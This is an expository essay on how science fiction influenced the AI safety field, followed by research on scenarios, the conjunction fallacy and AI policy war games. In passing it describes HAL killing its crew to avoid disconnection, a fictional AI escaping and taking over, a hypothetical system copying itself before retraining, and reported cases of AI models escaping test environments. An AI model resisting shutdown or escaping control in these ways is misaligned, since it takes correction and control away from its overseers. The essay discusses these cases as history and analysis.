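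Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot" for its factory-made workers, who rise up and kill everyone but one man. They act partly out of hatred for their masters, a motive that AI safety writers now often tell people to disregard. The play seems to have influenced the field mainly by provoking Isaac Asimov, who was tired of stories in which robots turn on their makers.

### Asimov's laws

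Asimov imagined robots built with safeguards, as other dangerous tools are. In his 1942 story "Runaround", every robot has to follow three laws. It may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

Safety writers mostly mention Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example of what would not work. When the film *I, Robot* came out in 2004, the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) put up a website named "3 Laws Unsafe". One problem is that nobody knows how to write a word like "harm" into a computer program. Taken literally, the first law also demands far too much. It forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, so the robot would have to stop them from smoking or skiing.

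Asimov knew that the laws could go wrong, since most of the plots depend on it. In "Runaround", a robot on Mercury is casually ordered to fetch selenium from a dangerous pool. It keeps circling the pool at the distance where the order and the rule to protect itself balance. The story clearly illustrates two goals in conflict, but because it is invented, it isn't evidence that real rules would fail. That evidence has to come from trying to define "harm", which anyone can attempt without reading the story.

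### I. J. Good and 2001

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what researchers now call the intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a still better one, which could do the same again. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that this condition came up so seldom outside science fiction, and wrote that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

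I. J. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on computers for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), in which the spaceship's computer, HAL 9000, kills most of the crew after learning that they plan to disconnect it. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name credits Good and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky with discoveries that made HAL possible. Clarke attributes HAL's breakdown to a conflict between its orders to hide the mission's purpose from the crew and its duty to be truthful with them. In this case the ideas went mostly from scientists to storytellers, and the film brought them to many people who would never have read Good's paper.

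### Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician, computer scientist and novelist. According to MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision*, he proposed in two novels, from 1984 and 1986, that technological progress would soon speed up so sharply that humanity would be unrecognisable afterwards. He called this the Singularity. In his later novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, scientists accidentally release the Blight, which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* describes as a galaxy-destroying entity.

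Vinge made the case directly in *Technological Singularity* (1993), at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. The essay quotes Good's argument, though without the remark about science fiction, and predicts that AI of greater than human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030. Vinge doubted that people could control such an AI. If it were confined but thought a million times faster than its guards, it would have nearly two years to plan during each minute of their time. He thought built-in rules would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make the AI less capable, and competitors would prefer the more dangerous versions.

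Vinge suggested that science-fiction writers may have felt the problem first, because they tried to write specific stories about what technology would do. The further they extrapolated, the more they met "an opaque wall across the future". A writer can't work out what a character much cleverer than any human would do next. That is a good reason to distrust detailed stories about superintelligence, but it is little evidence of whether or when anyone will build one.

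Vinge's most important reader was probably the teenage Yudkowsky. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message to an email list, Yudkowsky (1998) describes borrowing a collection of Vinge's stories from the library and finding a sentence about history reaching a singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". His first thought was that Vinge was right, and his second was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

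This is a very clear first-hand account, but the sentence comes from a note, not a story. In the note, Vinge discusses an early story of his about a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence, and recalls an editor's letter saying that nobody could write a story about a similarly enhanced human. The fiction led Yudkowsky to the book, where a paragraph of exposition influenced him.

Vinge did not persuade Yudkowsky that AI was dangerous. At first Yudkowsky was sure that superintelligent beings would be ethical and that people would therefore survive. By 1998 he accepted that they might take people apart for spare atoms, but he still wanted to bring the Singularity about. He became convinced some years later that building such an AI would be a disaster.

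Nate Soares, who later became Yudkowsky's co-author, told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* is probably a favourite book and that Vinge came to a meeting on AI alignment in 2015. But Soares also said that science fiction was not a big part of their personality. Soares remembered a different novel, *Ender's Game*, as an influence because it showed that an eleven-year-old could have skills and initiative.

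### Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is the story that people most often credit with bringing them into AI safety, though it has hardly any AI in it. Yudkowsky published it online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. 404 Media reports that it runs to about 660,000 words and calls it an explicit recruiting tool. In this version, Harry has grown up with an Oxford professor and arrives at Hogwarts determined to study magic by experiment.

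Many chapters are built around a finding from psychology or a method of reasoning. In an early one, Harry sets Hermione a puzzle that psychologists have used since 1960. He has a rule in mind for sets of three numbers, and 2-4-6 obeys it. She can suggest other sets, and he will say whether they obey it. She tries several that fit her guess, hears "yes" each time and announces the wrong rule. The rule is only that the numbers go up. She never tried a set that her guess ruled out, so none of her tests could have shown her that she was wrong.

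A reader can make the same mistake alongside Hermione and then watch for it elsewhere. Near the end of the story, Yudkowsky set readers an exam. Harry was surrounded by enemies and about to die, and readers had 60 hours to find a way out using what they had already read. If they failed, they would get a shorter and sadder ending. Few novelists have tested so directly whether readers can apply what they learn, though the test was about Harry's magic and science, and readers worked on it together.

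Reading HPMOR would not teach someone why an AI system might resist shutdown. Readers had to learn that from Yudkowsky's other writing, which was easy to find because he published the story under the name "Less Wrong". The LessWrong forum hosts the Sequences, a long series of his essays on reasoning, many of which discuss AI. *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* describes how Sonia Joseph, who first read HPMOR at 14 and read it four times in her teens, looked for more of Yudkowsky's writing and found the arguments about AI.

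### What researchers say about it

In his November 2025 essay *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Fiction*, the novelist and AI safety researcher Max Harms lists Neel Nanda, Alex Turner and Mihály Bárász among the AI researchers for whom the book was central, though Nanda's and Turner's own accounts are more complicated.

In *Transcript*, a talk to computer science students, Turner credits HPMOR with showing what it is like to care intensely about improving the world, and with giving "a sense that more is possible" in thinking well, which psychology classes had not done. Turner came to take AI risk seriously by a different route. In 2014 Turner scrolled past an article about Elon Musk's fear of extinction from AI and rolled their eyes. In 2018 Turner ignored the news coverage, looked for the best arguments on each side and decided that this first impression had been completely wrong.

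The book gave Turner a motive and some habits of mind, but it was the arguments that changed Turner's view of AI. In an early forum comment, Turner described the book as perhaps the best way to get someone to want to read the Sequences. Admiring the book also didn't commit Turner to its author's conclusions. In 2024, while working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Turner published an essay called "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong".

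Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, Nanda says HPMOR has "a very special place in my heart". But Nanda lists it with LessWrong and a university society as ways into effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nanda still planned to go into finance and chose AI safety almost at the last minute. Finding the research fun and being good at it were the main reasons Nanda stayed.

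Scott Alexander gives *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* much more credit. On an archive page about the book, Alexander recalls suggesting that Yudkowsky had more important things to do than write fan fiction, and admits to having been badly wrong. Alexander still meets MIT students who publicly say they work on AI safety because of an advisor, but "in private they admit it was the fanfic".

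Some funders treated HPMOR as a way to find talent. In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, recommended a $28,000 grant to Mikhail Yagudin to give copies to winners at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad. The fund was looking for able young people who might one day do important work, and Nanda, who had competed in the International Olympiad for Britain, is the kind of reader it had in mind. The plan would also have allowed a rough test of whether HPMOR creates safety researchers, by comparing what these winners went on to do with what winners from years without free copies did.

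### What surveys show

One comment on Harms's essay describes a 2014 reunion of Center for Applied Rationality workshop alumni. Some of them were looking for yes-or-no questions that would split the group in half, and the first that worked was "Are you here because of HPMOR?" That is a large share, but the organisation grew out of the same community as the book, and its reunion would have drawn the most enthusiastic members.

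Fiction appears less influential in broader surveys. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* asked members of the effective altruism movement how they first heard of it. The most common answer was a personal contact (16.3%), followed by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation (12.8%). HPMOR was not one of the options. Some people mentioned it in their comments, and the survey counted them under LessWrong.

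A survey by Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, is closer to the subject. Between September and November 2020, it questioned about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work on humanity's long-term future, including AI risk. It asked how they came to be "a person who pursues or might potentially pursue longtermist priority work", and then how they "first learned about EA/EA-adjacent ideas", which mostly meant effective altruism, rationality and the risk of human extinction.

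A researcher at Open Philanthropy sorted the answers by hand. In 36% of them (79 of 217), another person played some part in the first contact, and in about a quarter of all answers that person was the main route. Only about 4% named a class at school or university, and even fewer named Nick Bostrom's work. A surprising number credited *Wait But Why*, a blog with a long illustrated explanation of superintelligence, so plain exposition can bring people in too. LessWrong and HPMOR accounted for a somewhat larger share than in the broader survey. The median age at first contact was 20, and 27% were 18 or younger.

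The researcher had to use judgement to sort the answers. If a friend casually recommended HPMOR and the reader then spent months on LessWrong, the researcher counted HPMOR as the source, but credited the friend if they had contributed a lot to the experience. The researcher later wondered whether this distinction was wise or consistent.

First contact is also different from influence, and a single book seldom brings people into this work. The survey's respondents rated how 34 organisations, works and meeting places had affected them, from "Hindered my positive impact a lot" to "Helped me a lot to have positive impact". When Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points, no item received more than 10% of the total. When respondents could name any influence, they often chose something like a supportive family.

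### Later fiction by insiders

Harms's novel *Crystal Society* (2016), the first of a trilogy, is narrated by an AI, one of several minds with different goals that share a single robot body. Harms reports that several people in AI safety say it made them aware of the danger. One reader wrote that the trilogy was a major reason for their concern. They said it helped them see the difference between a mind that is merely faster than ours and one that is better in kind, and led them directly to Bostrom's work.

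That is a rare case of someone naming an idea that a story helped them grasp. The reader met the idea in the novel first, though it also appears outside fiction. Vinge makes the same distinction in two sentences of his essay, where he asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

In *Red Heart* (2025), Harms turned to a Chinese project to build human-level AI. Harms published the essay on the power of fiction the day the novel came out, so Harms had a book to sell, but is still fairly candid about fiction's drawbacks. Harms accepts that nearly everything that makes stories effective also works for falsehoods, and recalls insisting to an important person at a party that Disney does not own Disney World. Harms had got this false idea from a science-fiction novel read a few years before.

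"It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World", a 2022 short story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, deals with that problem by linking to real research papers throughout. In the story, an experimental AI at a technology company becomes far more capable during a training run, escapes and takes over. A reader who doubts that an AI could do something can often use the links to check how much of it researchers have already achieved. The papers support individual steps, but they can't show that the steps would follow one another as they do in the plot. The story's influence is harder to trace than HPMOR's, because many of its readers already followed AI research closely.

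### How much can these accounts prove?

One difficulty is that when people recall how they chose a career, they tend to pick out a few turning points and leave out the rest. Pride may also distort their accounts in either direction. Alexander's MIT students seem embarrassed to name a Harry Potter fan fiction in public, which would make surveys understate its influence. Within the community, though, having read it at 15 is something of a point of pride, which would make people overstate its influence.

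Selection bias is a bigger problem. Alexander puts HPMOR's readership in the hundreds of thousands, and AI safety is a small field, so almost everyone who read the book went on to do something else. Open Philanthropy invited people whom its advisers already considered promising. Nobody surveyed the readers who disliked Harry and gave up on the book early, or those who read the Sequences and were not convinced.

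Even people who remember accurately and answer honestly can't know what they would have done without HPMOR. A mathematically gifted teenager who enjoys 660,000 words about experiments and cognitive biases would probably have liked LessWrong anyway, and might have found it through a friend. Suppose half the people in a research group came to the subject through HPMOR, but three in five of those would otherwise have come another way within a few years. The book would then account for only a fifth of the group. Harms, who entered the field through Yudkowsky's technical work, doubts the common view that HPMOR did more than the Sequences to build the community, and sees no clear pattern in how people say they arrived.

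These sources show that people joined the field, but they don't show how well those people understood its main argument, and someone can join with a poor grasp of it. What people did next is better evidence of understanding. Turner compared the arguments on both sides, and Nanda spent a year trying out different research groups before deciding that the work mattered.

### The field's own warning

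Three years before starting HPMOR, Yudkowsky published *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), an essay on why people should not reason from stories. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, traces the phrase to a 2003 talk. Yudkowsky had noticed that more than half the people who heard about advanced AI immediately brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

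The essay's first objection is that storytellers can't express uncertainty, because a story has to choose a single version of the future. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien ship and is carrying a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%.

The second objection is that fiction leads people to consider ideas without first having evidence that they are worth considering. Each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities, so finding the right answer among 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the field to four. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to work out which answers are worth considering. Someone who begins by asking whether AIs will keep us in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has skipped that work and is considering the idea because a screenwriter chose it.

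Yudkowsky also thought that people treat films as if they were history. They don't believe that *The Terminator* happened, but they ask "Didn't that lead to nuclear war?" as they might about a real country. Yudkowsky had done it too. When someone cited a character in one of Vinge's novels as evidence that linking brains to computers would not make people much cleverer, Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, and only then realised that the reply was absurd.

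Someone can hold this view and still write fiction. Psychologists have tested the number puzzle in HPMOR on real people, so its soundness doesn't depend on Hermione's attempt at it. A story can also make someone want to study a subject without being evidence about it.

But the book can also leave readers feeling that careful reasoning could make them extraordinarily effective. That is a conclusion about the real world drawn from an invented case, since Harry's clear thinking keeps succeeding because Yudkowsky wrote it that way. Turner's "sense that more is possible" may be true, but Harry's victories are no evidence for it. Turner also told the students that reading HPMOR was the closest thing to living through such an experience, and that "the experience counts". The 2007 essay warns against exactly this kind of experience, which is invented but feels real.

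### Is AI risk just science fiction?

Some critics think the field's origins in fiction still shape its ideas. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that science fiction attracts scientists and engineers to certain ideas, valid or not, and crowds out alternatives. On this view, superintelligence and the Singularity are fantasies of immortality and limitless power in technical language, and one could often replace either term with "magic" or "deity" without changing the meaning. Grba adds that such speculation distracts from present harms and makes AI companies look important and responsible.

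*The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) mostly criticizes the AI industry. Finn calls AI "a science fictional idea" partly because companies are trying to build something that nobody properly understands even in people. Executives and researchers talk about their products in terms of *Her* and *The Terminator*, which helps make a set of commercial choices look inevitable. Finn doesn't dismiss the danger, though, and opens the essay with recent cases in which AI models escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems.

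The history partly supports the critics. Turing, Wiener and Good all mentioned fiction when they warned about intelligent machines, Vinge wrote it, and Yudkowsky discovered the subject in a book of fiction. Reading the same stories could well have narrowed researchers' attention, so that they spent years on a single brilliant machine that escapes and less time on more mundane failures.

However, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel about atomic bombs, and regarded it as only fiction. According to Harms, Szilard remembered the novel in 1933, when Ernest Rutherford had just dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and he set out to prove Rutherford wrong. Nuclear weapons are no less real because a novelist described them first, and the evidence that they were possible came from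 physicists, after the discovery of fission at the end of 1938.

Grba goes beyond origins to criticise the arguments themselves, but not always accurately. Grba says that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would emerge, though *Superintelligence* has a chapter on the possible routes. Grba also finds no reason to expect that software with a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, whereas Bostrom claims that a system might seek power as a means to almost any purpose. A stronger objection, which doesn't depend on fiction's influence, is that superintelligence would be unprecedented, so nobody can check forecasts about it against earlier cases.

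How researchers came to worry about AI matters when people cite their number as evidence of danger. If many of them joined the field because they loved the same book, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately. Nanda similarly says that having friends who all believe in AI risk is encouraging but makes it hard to tell whether the belief is nonsense. The views of people who came to worry by another route are therefore the most informative. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said in 2023 that he had expected AI more intelligent than people to be at least 30 to 50 years away. He changed his mind after seeing what language models could do.

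## Does imagining a future in detail improve judgement?

Imagining one future in detail tends to make people think it more likely, even when they know it is invented. Imagining several contrasting futures reduces this effect and may help people find weaknesses in a plan, but there is little evidence that it makes their probability estimates more accurate.

### Kahn, Wack and the first scenarios

Herman Kahn developed scenarios in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force on nuclear war. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Kahn had no real cases to study and wrote invented ones. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener explain that a scenario should show how a situation could come about, step by step, and what each party could do at each step to prevent it or help it along. They thought writing out the steps also forced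 analysts to deal with details they could otherwise avoid. A strategist can write "the crisis escalates" without saying how, but the author of a scenario has to decide who gives which order, and may notice that the two governments have no quick way to talk to each other.

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack used scenarios to change how managers at the oil company Shell thought. Oil had been cheap and plentiful for years, and the managers planned as if it would stay that way. Wack's team argued that for it to do so, several unlikely things would have to happen at once, which Wack called miracles. For example, oil-producing countries would have to keep pumping as much as customers wanted, although some already earned more than they could spend. In October 1973 Arab producers cut supplies, and by January the price had roughly quadrupled.

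Wack offered the scenarios to get managers thinking about a world of scarce oil before they had to work in one, not as predictions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, call Shell's work perhaps the most famous case of scenario analysis and say that it helped the company significantly outperform its competitors. But Shell is only one company, and much of the account comes from its own planners. Wack also admitted that the early scenarios had interested managers without changing what much of the company did. In addition, people rarely retell cases where a company prepared carefully for a future that never came.

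### How planners build a set

Methods vary, but planners usually begin with a decision, such as how many inspectors a government should hire to check on AI companies over the next five years. They list whatever could affect the answer, from the supply of chips to public opinion, and separate what is nearly certain from what is not. Wack's example of near-certainty was flooding on the Ganges. Once heavy rain has fallen in the upper basin, cities downstream will flood within days, so every scenario has to include the flood.

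The planners pick two uncertain items that matter a great deal and don't depend much on each other. They might choose how fast AI improves and whether a few companies or many can build the best systems. Combining the two gives four futures. They write an account of how the world reaches each one and check it for contradictions.

Then the planners test the plan in all four futures. Twenty inspectors who visit each company once a year would cope with three companies and slow progress, but not with two hundred companies. If progress were fast, yearly visits would miss entire generations of AI systems. The government might therefore hire twenty people but also arrange to borrow specialists at short notice. Finally, the planners choose early signs of which future is arriving, such as how many months a small company needs to match the leader. They don't have to estimate how likely each future is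 at any stage.

### The conjunction fallacy

Scenarios can mislead people who use them to judge likelihood. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) with a description of Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable.

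Tversky and Kahneman tested whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist. They had other students rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them less reason to read it that way, and 82% still rated the combination higher. When students could choose which statement to bet on, 56% picked the combination. Doctors made the same error when they ranked a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked an unlikely symptom together with a likely one above the unlikely symptom alone.

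Other experiments tested forecasts. At a congress on forecasting in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the chance of an event in 1983, while others estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause. Students answered similar questions. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means).

| Event in 1983 | Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause | Cause added |
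|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% | The Soviet Union invades Poland |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% | Oil prices rise dramatically |
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% | An earthquake in California |

Adding the invasion of Poland to the description more than tripled the estimate, although it could only make the combined event less probable. No individual forecaster was inconsistent, since each saw only one version. Those who saw the short version may not have thought of Poland. Someone who reads a single AI scenario is in much the same position as the forecasters who saw the long version, because the scenario supplies a cause and the reader doesn't also see the outcome described without one.

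Motives have a similar effect. Tversky and Kahneman described a businessman under police investigation and asked students to rank what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% did, even though this ruled out every other motive. They found that a motive makes an event seem likelier most when it is plausible but would not have occurred to people at once. Writers of AI scenarios look for such details. "The delivery company's system copies itself the night before engineers retrain it" sounds more reasonable than "the delivery company's system copies itself", but it can't be more likely.

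### Ten likely steps

The same problem grows with the length of a story. A path of ten steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, has only about an 11% chance of happening in full, and even the first five steps have only about a 33% chance. A reader who considers each step will find it likely, and may finish the story believing that the whole path is likely too.

This arithmetic is easy to misuse. If each step really has a 90% chance, the whole path has a 35% chance, so correcting a modest error about each step more than triples the answer. A sceptic can also make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps and slightly underestimating the chance of each.

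A detailed scenario can be unlikely to come true even when its ending is likely. Suppose an AI system could escape its developer's control in ten independent ways, each with a 5% chance of happening. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A scenario that describes one of the ten in detail has at most a 5% chance of coming true, but its ending has about a 40% chance. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios favour outcomes that come from one sequence of likely steps over outcomes that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. A detailed story can therefore lead readers to overestimate the path it describes and overlook the others. The example supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that the Sable story could be wrong in every detail and its ending still likely. But it takes separate evidence to show that the other paths exist and how likely they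 are.

The LessWrong essay *Burdensome Details* recommends challenging each detail of a prediction, for instance by asking a futurist whose story involves China how they know it will be China. This is good advice for a forecast. In a scenario for testing plans, however, the writer may have chosen China only because the story needed a country, and the useful question is whether the plan would still work with a different country.

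### How imagining an event changes its apparent likelihood

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without a clever plot. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming American presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than the other students did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the results they predicted for the season itself. In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave similar answers to those who only pictured it.

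Carroll thought that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine. *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review by the psychologist Derek Koehler, proposes instead that people imagine or explain something by temporarily assuming it is true and considering how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile they stop looking for alternatives and interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Their confidence rises because they have examined only one possibility.

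Explaining an event can make it seem more likely even to people who know it is invented. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, describe a 1977 experiment in which people read a psychiatric patient's case history and explained why the patient might later have done something, such as committing suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical but still came to think it more likely. In another experiment, people who had explained a theory about society remained more confident in it a week later.

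These experiments measured belief, so they are about persuasion. They also suggest that a scenario can mislead its writers as well as its readers. Someone who spends months explaining how AI could take over by 2030 is doing a much longer version of Carroll's exercise, and will probably end up more confident in that future than the evidence justifies.

### Can people imagine too many futures?

Adding scenarios does not always solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reports experiments in which specialists considered various ways a country's future could unfold, including whether Canada would stay together or Quebec would leave. After working through the scenarios, they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

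An expert might start with a 75% chance that Canada stays together and a 25% chance that it breaks up. Asked to picture particular ways of breaking up, the expert gives 15% to a referendum, 15% to a constitutional dispute and 10% to an economic crisis. Each figure seems reasonable, but they add up to a 40% chance of a break-up. If the expert still thinks there is a 75% chance that Canada stays together, the total is 115%.

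Tetlock found this most often among "foxes", people who draw on many ideas and who generally forecast better than those with one big theory. They could easily see how each story might happen, so they gave too much weight to too many of them. Scenarios helped more when experts looked backwards. Imagining how past events could have turned out differently made them less inclined to think the actual result had been inevitable.

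Dividing an outcome into parts can also correct an estimate that was too low. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students the probability that a randomly chosen death had natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When other students gave separate figures for heart disease, cancer and all other natural causes, the figures added up to 73%. The true share was about 92%, so the second group was closer. But dividing an outcome into parts raises its estimated probability whether the original estimate was too low or too high, and nobody knows which is true of estimates of AI risk.

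### Evidence for using several futures

Hirt and Markman ran three experiments to test whether explaining a second possible outcome of an event would undo the bias created by explaining the first. Participants who explained two outcomes gave less biased estimates than those who explained one. In the first two experiments, this happened even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first, apparently because explaining it prompted people to think of further possibilities. The third experiment showed that the alternative has to seem plausible. If the same is true of AI scenarios, adding an implausible good outcome will do little to balance a frightening one.

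A person who has explained both a catastrophe and a smooth transition will no longer be biased toward whichever they explained first, but their probability estimate may still be far from accurate. When people considered several futures in Tetlock's experiments, their probabilities became less consistent. However, Tetlock's experts gave separate probabilities to many outcomes, while Hirt and Markman's participants made an overall judgement after explaining only one or two.

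Few researchers have run controlled tests of scenario planning itself. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported one in 2013, with about 250 management students. Students who went through a full scenario exercise were less swayed by how a problem was worded, such as whether it stressed possible gains or losses. They also did better on the researchers' measure of decision quality. The decision was a classroom exercise, so nobody could see how it would have turned out.

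In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported field experiments with professional transport infrastructure planners. Judging investments against several scenarios did not reliably make the planners less confident, but it moved them toward options they could adapt later. This shift is what we would expect if the method helps people prepare for more than one future, but it doesn't show that the flexibility was worth the extra cost.

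There is even less evidence about whether scenario planning improves results. When Clare Harries reviewed the subject in 2003, the case for it rested mostly on the histories of organisations that had used scenarios. These histories have the same weakness as the Shell story, because well-run companies may be more likely both to plan with scenarios and to succeed for other reasons.

### Five futures for AI

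The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* applies the method to AI policy. It describes five futures, each with two endings, so that officials can test their policies against all of them. The futures differ mainly in whether AI research by AI systems leads to rapid progress, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. In one, progress plateaus, while others involve an arms race or a very rapid takeoff.

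The Centre for Future Generations has also published an unusually full account of how it built the set. Its researchers reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold and whether the major powers sign a safety agreement. From the 512 possible combinations of answers, they discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They grouped the rest into about ten stories and revised the stories with advice from 20 experts.

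Consulting the experts improved the first draft, in which the arms race ended in open conflict. Some experts thought the rival powers might avoid war and settle into a long standoff, so the researchers wrote both endings. The two endings would call for quite different policies.

The selection also involved judgements that a reader of the finished stories would not notice. For example, the researchers ruled out an arms race in any future where AI does not greatly speed up AI research, because they thought governments would then have too little reason to race. But governments can race because of a mistaken belief, as in the late 1950s, when American politicians demanded more missiles to close a nonexistent gap with the Soviet Union.

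The researchers also left out futures in which anyone can download very powerful AI models but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They considered misuse more relevant to policy, though they did not think these futures unlikely. That choice is sensible for testing plans, but it means readers can't treat the share of scenarios that end badly as a probability. The researchers considered giving each scenario a likelihood and decided against it.

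The set could help, for example, a government that plans to run its public services on AI models it can download for free. In one ending of the plateau scenario, this works well and keeps prices low. In the other, researchers break the safeguards on such a model, hackers use the unrestricted versions that spread online for a wave of cyberattacks, and governments hastily ban the open publication of large models. In a different scenario, dominated by a few big companies, the United States starts to restrict open models by 2027. The government's supply of models could therefore stop for two separate reasons. It could prepare by making sure it can switch to another supplier, without deciding which future is most likely.

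Scenarios also go out of date. In the plateau scenario, AI progress has largely stalled by late 2026 and investors are losing interest, whereas AI has actually continued to improve quickly. This doesn't count against the researchers' judgement, because they never said that progress would stall. But an official who still gives all five scenarios equal attention would be spending a fifth of it on one that already looks unlikely.

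### Intelligence Rising

In a tabletop exercise, people act out a crisis or a possible future and make decisions for the governments, companies or AI systems involved. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about competition to build advanced AI. Players form teams that represent two governments and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. The teams choose their actions without seeing the others' choices, and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator decides what happens next, sometimes by rolling dice. The game ends when someone builds AI that could transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did, which usually takes about four hours of play.

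Gruetzemacher and colleagues collected the lessons that three facilitators drew from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play, between 2020 and 2024. In the games, governments usually reacted to problems too late. Teams often stole AI secrets from one another, which could overturn a game near the end. Teams rarely agreed to slow down, and when they did, somebody commonly broke the agreement. No team delayed releasing the most advanced AI over safety concerns, although the facilitator almost always offered the choice. Results were best when teams began cooperating early and could check that others were keeping their promises.

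The games can't validate alarm about reckless competition, though Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about it. The designers built some of the results into the rules, so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. The three facilitators had all helped design the game, and they also decided how the players' actions turned out and wrote the paper. They had completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

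No team delayed, even though many players already knew the arguments about AI safety. The game may have encouraged this, because players lose nothing real if the world ends, and a team that waits may miss its last chance to win. A real company would have more to lose, but it would also face commercial pressures that the players did not.

The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be, so that players would take rapid change seriously. Real progress was then closer to the game's speed than to their estimates. This is a reason not to assume that the most comfortable estimate is the realistic one. It isn't evidence that games can predict the future, because the designers chose the speed for its effect on players.

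The games have been better at raising questions. After watching teams attack a rival that was about to win, the facilitators concluded that the losing side would need a guarantee of its independence. That led them to ask what could stop a country from breaking that guarantee once it had the most powerful AI. Researchers can work on this question even if they find the game's events far-fetched.

It is unclear whether the games have improved anyone's judgement. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where the project began, says that players complete surveys before and after the game, but no results appear to have been published. The facilitators had the impression that players could change their beliefs a great deal, and that many became humbler about planning and more aware of how uncertain the future is. CSER's page *Intelligence Rising* says that one aim is to make transformative AI and its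 risks "feel more plausible". That aim is to persuade players, though the page also lists teaching them about AI governance.

Surveys of this kind are possible with busy people, although many don't finish them. UMass Lowell describes a study in which 949 decision-makers tried out climate policies in a simulation, and about 32% completed the surveys both before and after. To test judgement, researchers would have to do more than ask players what they believe. They could give the same flawed AI policy to people who have played and to similar people still waiting to play, and see which group finds more flaws. They could also ask both groups for forecasts about the next year and score the forecasts later.

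### Which uses does the evidence support?

Testing plans is the best-supported use of scenarios. A plan that fails in a plausible future has a real weakness, however likely that future is, and the experiment with transport planners suggests that professionals respond to scenarios by choosing more flexible options. But flexibility costs money, and governments can't prepare for everything. To choose between protections, they need some idea of how likely each danger is, which scenarios can't provide.

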